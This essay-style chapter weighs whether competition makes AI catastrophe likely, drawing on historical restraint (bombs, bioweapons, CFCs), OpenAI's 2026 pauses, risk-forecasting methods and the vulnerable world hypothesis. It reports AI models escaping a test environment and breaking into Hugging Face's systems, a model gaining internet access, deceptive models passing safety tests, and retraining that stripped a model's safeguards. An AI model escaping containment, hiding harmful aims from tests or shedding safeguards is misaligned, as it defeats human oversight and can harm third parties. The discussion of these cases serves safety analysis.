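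Even during a world war, competition didn't produce the atomic bomb quickly or automatically, despite the enormous military advantage it offered. According to Ord, all five of the major powers he studied tried to develop a bomb, but only the United States made the huge commitment it required. The American programme spent three years under a poorly run committee, whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered. Once the government committed itself, it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. If Oliphant had stayed at home, the war might have ended before anyone had a bomb. But the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the world probably wouldn't have gone without one for long.

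### Germs and refrigerators

Governments have had more success in giving up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and stockpiling, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

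The treaty had no inspectors, so each side had to guess what the other was doing. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he had long believed the Americans were cheating too.

Competition doesn't always force rivals to match each other. American officials suspected the Soviet breach, but the United States did not resume its biological weapons programme. Germs spread unpredictably and act slowly, and a country with nuclear weapons doesn't need biological ones to deter an attack, so the Soviet programme gained little that its rivals had to match. This supports Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, since the weapon that most governments gave up offered no overwhelming advantage. It also shows that a treaty can be useful even if a major power breaks it.

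The clearest success in replacing a dangerous design involved refrigerators. Early models used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. Around 1930 manufacturers began to switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn or poison people and so seemed safer.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because each cycle of reactions leaves it unchanged. No manufacturer could change that chemistry, but a refrigerator can work without CFCs, so the danger from refrigerators was design-contingent.

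Industry resisted for years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986. It could develop substitutes to sell, and a worldwide limit would stop rivals from undercutting it with the old product. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined. It limited production, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer countries to switch. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers, and the ozone layer is recovering.

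Competition didn't prevent the CFC phase-out because the Montreal Protocol changed what companies were competing to sell. The substitutes also worked about as well at a modest cost, and anyone could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. AI has only a few leading developers, which should make an agreement easier. But no design known to be safe yet performs as well as the systems they sell, and nobody can yet detect dangerous aims in an AI as reliably as chemists detect CFCs.

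Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

### Which cases get counted

Famous examples can mislead people on both sides, because technologies that changed the world are widely known, while a weapon that nobody built leaves no ruins and few records. Suppose 100 dangerous technologies became possible and people built 60. If historians remember 90% of those built and 10% of the rest, they will remember 54 that were built and 4 that were not. Someone judging by those 58 examples would conclude that people build 93% of dangerous technologies, when the true figure is 60%.

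Anyone who looks for restraint can make the opposite mistake and overestimate it. If 30 of the 40 unbuilt technologies offered hardly any advantage, leaving them unbuilt took little restraint. In that case, people turned down only 10 of the 70 worth having, or 14%.

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, has looked for examples of restraint. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace listed valuable technologies that people have restricted or neglected, including human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and much medical research. The list shows that strong incentives don't always prevail, but not how often they fail, because Grace chose the examples to make a point and, as she noted, some of the weapons on the list may not be very useful. Many of the technologies are also recent enough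 that Barnett and colleagues could call the restraint a delay.

Counting attempts as well as successes would help. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looks for past efforts that resemble work on AI safety. These were attempts to prevent a new kind of danger, begun about fifteen years or more ahead, when most respected scientists were unconcerned and there was little chance to learn from feedback. Few such efforts seem to have succeeded, but AI Impacts points out that this justifies pessimism only if many people tried. Its four fairly good examples are Szilard's patent, his secrecy campaign, the letter to Roosevelt and a novel by H. G. Wells. Examples from one physicist and one novelist are too few to estimate a success rate.

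Like these lists, Japan's guns, fission, biological weapons and CFCs are not a random sample, but they suggest some conditions that help restraint last. In Japan and under the Montreal Protocol, nearly everyone who could build the dangerous version faced the same rule. Biological weapons and CFCs also offered no advantage that others had to match, because alternatives did the same job. The 1939 campaign to keep fission research secret met neither condition and failed within weeks.

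### AI companies under pressure

AI companies have supplied evidence for both sides of the argument. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles severe risks from its models. The new version lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

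There is some logic to this, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little danger. But the reasoning works less well for misalignment, because each new system may have harmful aims of its own. And if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to loosen their standards. The clause is strong evidence that OpenAI expects pressure from rivals, but not that it has given in to that pressure.

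In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some of its AI training, which a simple version of the competition argument wouldn't predict. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

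OpenAI described great costs and delays to its research, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." Its new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so computing that used to be enough for 120 runs is now enough for 100. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers, although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

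Anthropic, its closest rival, didn't join the pause. Days earlier it had argued, with a 186-page risk report, that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. It may have been right, or it may not have wanted to fall behind, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Any agreement that let each company judge its own safeguards would have the same problem.

OpenAI's restraint also had limits, as Altman expected to release new models soon despite the pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the pause. Demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

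By then, Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). A few days later, Altman said that focusing more on safety would have a downside but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

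OpenAI soon paused again. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

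These pauses count against the view that no company will ever give up time for safety. But according to the competition argument, companies can choose freely for a while and only can't keep up a serious handicap for long. Two pauses that together lasted less than four weeks don't refute that. They also followed accidents for which OpenAI could be blamed, so the company had commercial as well as moral reasons to act. The monitoring is a better test because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. If it still does so in five years, and rivals that don't monitor have gained no advantage, the competition argument will look much weaker.

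Many people inside the industry doubt that companies can slow down much by themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, a few weeks after the company declined to pause alone.

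In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Governments could block risky training. A company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would slow the fastest part of the race and apply to every leading American company at once, though it couldn't bind developers in China.

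OpenAI has moved in the same direction, supporting voluntary standards with its rivals and international rules on when development should slow or stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI also described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. But it hasn't specified the first threshold or what evidence a company would need to pass it.

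These proposals support the claim that competition hurts a company that slows down alone, because a company that could slow down without harm would have less reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals. But companies have other reasons to ask for regulation, so the proposals are not conclusive evidence. Rules can burden smaller competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to look responsible. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

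DuPont also had selfish reasons to support limits on CFCs, and the limits worked. Companies' motives matter less than whether they could trust one another to keep an agreement. Joliot thought Szilard's plan was reasonable but published anyway, partly because he didn't believe everyone else would keep to it. The leaders of AI companies now say publicly that they want to slow down together, which is more than the other physicists got from the French in 1939. But they have not yet agreed on a limit that would require any of them to stop.

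## Is the inference about AI weaker than Szilard's?

If AI companies agreed on a limit, they would build different systems from the ones they would build in an open race, and the chance of harm would change. A formula separates the two parts of that chance:

P(harm) = Σ P(developers build the design) × P(harm, if they build it)

The sign Σ means working out the product for every possible design and adding up the results. (This assumes that developers end up with a single design. If many groups build dangerous systems, the risks can accumulate, as in the calculation about many AI projects.)

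The second factor is the same for every workable design if the danger is a natural-law one, so choosing another design doesn't help. If the danger is design-contingent, the second factor differs between designs. Competition changes the first factor by affecting which design developers choose.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a careful design has a 5% risk of catastrophe and a fast one has a 60% risk. If there is an 80% chance that developers build the careful one, the total risk is

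0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 16%

If competition lowers that chance to 10%, the total risk is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 54.5%

If both designs had a 60% risk, the total would be 60% whatever developers chose.

Competition can therefore more than triple the risk without making either design more dangerous. But it can't raise the total above 60%, the risk of the fast design. Someone who thinks competition makes catastrophe nearly certain has to show that developers will choose the fast design and that this design is nearly certain to cause one.

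The step from 16% to 54.5% also requires a social-science claim about what companies, customers and governments will do. The evidence for such claims comes from cases like Japan's guns, CFCs and OpenAI's pauses, which people can interpret in more than one way. Szilard needed no such claim to conclude that a suitable element could sustain a chain reaction, but he would have needed one to predict that a government would build a bomb. He was hardly better placed to make that prediction than someone forecasting AI is today.

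A single measurement also generalizes less well in AI than in nuclear physics. When Szilard and Zinn saw neutrons coming from uranium in New York, they learned something about uranium in Berlin too. A test that finds no harmful aims in one AI model is much weaker evidence about the next model, because developers may train it differently.

### Where a probability could come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can replace the invented 5% and 60% with real numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

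Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

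Asteroids show how a theory can help. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, so they can model how impact frequency falls as energy rises and extrapolate to larger asteroids. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. This works because an impact is a purely physical event. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

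That leaves judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting things like political events) spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | close to 0% |
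| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. Track records can't show whom to trust either, because extinction is too unlike the events that forecasters have predicted before. Rare events are also a poor test of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

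Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Their criticism is persuasive, but much of it would have applied to Szilard too. In 1933 there was no reference class of chain reactions, and physics supported a conditional claim without establishing how likely the condition was. Fermi's ten per cent was a guess of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Asteroids are unusual even among natural-law dangers, because small ones hit the earth all the time, so past impacts can be used to estimate the risk. By early 1939 physicists knew from theory which number to measure, but AI researchers don't have such a theory yet.

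One reader replied to the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They promise to defend this forecast in a later essay, but it needs as much support as the forecasts they criticise.

Another reader pointed out that astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, since it won't exist unless people build it, and those who do will make it at least somewhat controllable because customers want that. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A milder conclusion is that forecasters should estimate the risk of each design separately, as in the formula, before asking which one people will build.

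### When evidence doesn't settle the matter

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a perfectly rational forecaster might not find a single correct probability for such a catastrophe. The essay calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific approaches reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep collecting data that bring their estimates together. The evidence about AI so far fits both the view that everything will be fine and the view that it won't.

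The argument uses Bayes' rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if AI is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if AI is safe. Suppose the dangerous view implies a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and the safe view implies none. A year without catastrophe then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so close to 1 that it hardly changes anyone's mind. After ten such years, someone who started out 90% sure of the dangerous view is still 88% sure, and someone who started out 10% sure is 8% sure.

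The essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't make the two sides agree. That is overstated for this example, because after a thousand quiet years the first person's 90% would have fallen to less than one in 50 million. The claim is true only if the danger starts at a level of ability that AI hasn't reached. Both sides then expect every year before that to be quiet, so quiet years give neither side a reason to change its estimate. Warnings about superintelligence usually describe a danger of this kind.

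People may also give the same theory very different starting probabilities because they disagree about which theories are simple. In one mathematical version of the rule that simpler theories deserve more trust, each extra binary digit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. The number of digits depends on the concepts a person already has. If a theory of AI takeover needs ten more digits in one person's vocabulary than in another's, its starting probability is about a thousand times lower for the first person.

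New evidence can even increase disagreement. If an AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it. Another may expect the news to alarm governments into regulating AI before anything worse happens.

### Stars on a die

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? The answer depends on what the question means:

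| Question | Lohn's term | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | Belief | 1/6, since one side certainly has a star |
| How likely is a star, judging by the sides seen so far? | Probability | 1/3 |
| How much room does the evidence leave for a star? | Plausibility | 4/6, since only two sides are certainly blank |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If someone looked at the other sides of the die, all three answers would become the same.

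Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups might still agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

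The implied probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, for and against. In this example, the groups disagree only about how much evidence there is that AI is safe. Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups thought this way, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust, so part of their disagreement was about how far to trust a priori reasoning.

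The distinction also matters when someone combines opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If neither has any evidence against it, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If they are also 85% and 80% confident that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule for combining evidence gives about 4%.

Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. In 1933, Szilard had almost no evidence that a suitable element existed and little evidence that none did, so the Belief was near zero and the Plausibility was high. A single probability would not have shown how much he could learn by testing elements.

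However, the experts would still be guessing, and Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining their answers can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. High Plausibility also isn't enough to justify drastic action, because someone who knew nothing about a danger would have to give it a Plausibility of 100%.

### Acting without a theory

Governments often can't wait for a good theory. Szilard asked Joliot to consider secrecy before anyone had measured the neutrons from fission. He was right not to wait, because he feared the publication of that measurement. A precaution can be worthwhile even if nobody knows the exact risk. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, so a government can justify it without deciding whether that chance is 1% or 12%.

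A precaution that costs $100 billion, though, is worth the money only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore matters most for expensive measures such as a long halt to AI development, and much less for testing and monitoring. The calculation changes if the disaster is extinction, because many people would put the damage far above $1 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a tiny risk.

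Yudkowsky and Soares give another reply in their dialogue about the warming bricks, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. The speakers, Simplicio and Salviati, are named after Galileo's characters. Simplicio says that every self-reinforcing process has a limit, so stacking more bricks must be safe. Salviati answers that a bullet's speed has a limit too, but the bullet can still pierce skin. When Simplicio then appeals to the experts' uncertainty about the threshold, Salviati treats that uncertainty as a reason to stop.

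Whether he is right depends on how many layers Simplicio plans to build. Suppose the best guess is that the pile explodes at 100 layers. The table compares being certain of this with believing the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 140 layers.

| Planned height | Chance of explosion if the threshold is certainly 100 | Chance if it could be anywhere from 60 to 140 |
|---|---|---|
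| 80 layers | 0% | 25% |
| 120 layers | 100% | 75% |

Ignorance raises the risk from the lower pile and reduces the risk from the higher one. Salviati's point is a good answer to people who feel safe because the danger is probably some way off. It doesn't show that ignorance always raises the risk, but a 75% chance of an explosion is still too high to justify building the higher pile.

These figures also assume that a threshold exists. If the chance of that were only 50%, the risk at 80 layers would fall from 25% to 12.5%, which is still far too high for a pile in the middle of Chicago.

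### What would count against the argument

Some critics complain that people who predict an AI catastrophe can dismiss any evidence by saying that AI is different. When told that people have kept control of earlier technologies, these forecasters answer that no earlier technology was smarter than people. When told of a practical obstacle, such as the time it takes to build factories, they answer that a superintelligence would find a way around it. And if today's models behave well, their answer is that the models aren't superintelligent yet. Observations can't support a theory that can be made to fit any observation.

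However, claiming that a new case differs from past ones can be reasonable. No nuclear reaction known in 1933 gave off more neutrons than it took in, so a forecaster who relied on past cases would have dismissed Szilard's idea. History is a poor guide to some questions about AI for a similar reason. Electricity and television never replaced human thinking, but nobody had good reason to expect them to.

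Szilard could also name exactly what his idea required, an element that multiplied neutrons. His idea could be refuted, and he gave it up when his last candidate failed, though others discovered fission that same month.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends that people who disagree choose an observable event in advance and agree on which way it should change their minds. One of its examples is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. If both sides accept this as a step toward catastrophe, they should raise their estimates of the risk if it happens and lower them if AI systems have plenty of opportunities but never do it.

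Several other observations would count against the prediction that current training methods will produce dangerous aims in very capable systems:

- Researchers predict from the training data which models will misbehave and how, and their predictions keep coming true as models become more capable.
- One team secretly trains harmful aims into some models, and another team that doesn't know which ones finds nearly all of them.
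- Misbehaviour becomes rarer over several generations of more capable models, in tests that the models can't distinguish from real use.

The claim about competition needs a separate test, such as whether OpenAI can keep paying for its safety monitoring without falling behind rivals.

Good behaviour in ordinary tests is weaker evidence, because a deceptive model would try to behave well too. Suppose an honest model passes such a test 95% of the time and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is deceptive should lower this only to 49% after it passes. But if deceptive models passed an examination of their internal workings only 20% of the time, and honest models still passed 95% of the time, a pass would lower the chance from 50% to 17%.

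Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence might fool even the better examination. That is possible, but they would have to say roughly when they expect such tests to stop working, and why. Otherwise no test result could reassure them. Sceptics who blame every alarming incident on an artificial test or a careless engineer should likewise be able to describe an incident that would change their minds.

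### What nature allows

The danger discussed so far comes from an AI system's goals. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) says this emphasis is a mistake. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He thinks the deeper problem is the power that comes from understanding nature, whether people or machines use it. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without the knowledge that made the weapons possible. A superintelligence would make such discoveries much faster, and some of them might be what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy ways to kill most or all of humanity.

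Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses a thought experiment about Szilard to show why this would be so dangerous. In it, Szilard finds an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion, by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He wants other physicists to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. Even a government that believed him would have to shut down physics departments, and later perhaps confiscate glass and batteries. Sooner or later someone else would make the same discovery, and some people would use it.

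Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. That was luck, since nobody chose it. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that technological development will eventually produce something that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless people greatly improve policing and international cooperation. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

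People could live in such a world for a long time without knowing it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once someone learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start a fire that might spread across the planet.

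If Nielsen is right, part of the argument for AI risk resembles Szilard's after all. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that any superintelligence, however well its developers train it, reveals a recipe for ruin that someone then uses. If this is independent of the earlier risks, the careful design's risk rises from 5% to

1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%

and the fast design's risk rises from 60% to 64%. Even a system with no harmful aims at all would carry a 10% risk, and better alignment couldn't remove it.

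An aligned system could refuse to reveal anything dangerous, but Nielsen expects other developers to build systems that don't refuse. Armies will want unrestricted answers, and so will people who believe knowledge should be free. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining a publicly available model to be much more helpful to someone seeking dangerous viruses.

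Nielsen even suspects that alignment research makes things worse. For example, training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very popular product, and its success attracted money and talent to the race. The warning is fair, but alignment still matters under the formula. With the numbers above, replacing the fast design with the careful one reduces the risk by almost 50 percentage points, so alignment research would have to greatly speed up dangerous discoveries to cancel out that benefit.

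### Who has access, and who is prepared

Even if nature allows a recipe for ruin, whether anyone uses it successfully also depends on people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If only 10,000 people could use a dangerous technology, and they were no more destructive than average, a rate of one in a million would give an expected 0.01 such people among them. Bostrom suggests ways to limit access, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines.

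This doesn't work if the ingredients are as common as glass. Bostrom suggests that preventing attacks might then require measures such as making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. He leaves open whether such surveillance would be worth its own dangers.

People can also prepare defences. Nielsen points out that even whether a recipe for a pandemic virus exists depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight the virus. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen compares the problem to fire. Anyone can start a fire for almost nothing, and no manufacturer could solve this by making a safer match. Americans live with the danger because they pay for protection, much of it built into their houses. In 2014 they spent about $273 billion on it and lost about $55 billion to fires.

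AI has begun to uncover weaknesses, though in mathematics rather than physics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method that cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any system in use.

The next discovery did concern systems in use. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the companies announced that each had discovered weaknesses in cryptography on which internet security depends. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". Changing an AI model's training could not have removed them, and a perfectly aligned model could also have found them.

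But people choose which cryptography they use. Newer standards rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses, so the danger to a bank or a hospital is design-contingent even though the mathematical facts are fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods.

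Companies can also limit who uses an AI system's most dangerous abilities. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it at first let only trusted testers use the model's most powerful hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Such measures mostly gain time. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses independently, so a third may well find them too. The companies warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. In August 2026 an industry letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, described a "defenders' window" in which AI can help people repair old flaws before attackers exploit them. According to the letter, this would make the digital world much more secure "if we act decisively".

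Cryptography is also an unusually favourable case, because the replacement already existed when the companies found the weaknesses. Even so, the new standards can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. After the first infections with a new disease, people might still have to develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and distribute them. How long that took would depend partly on what governments had paid for beforehand.
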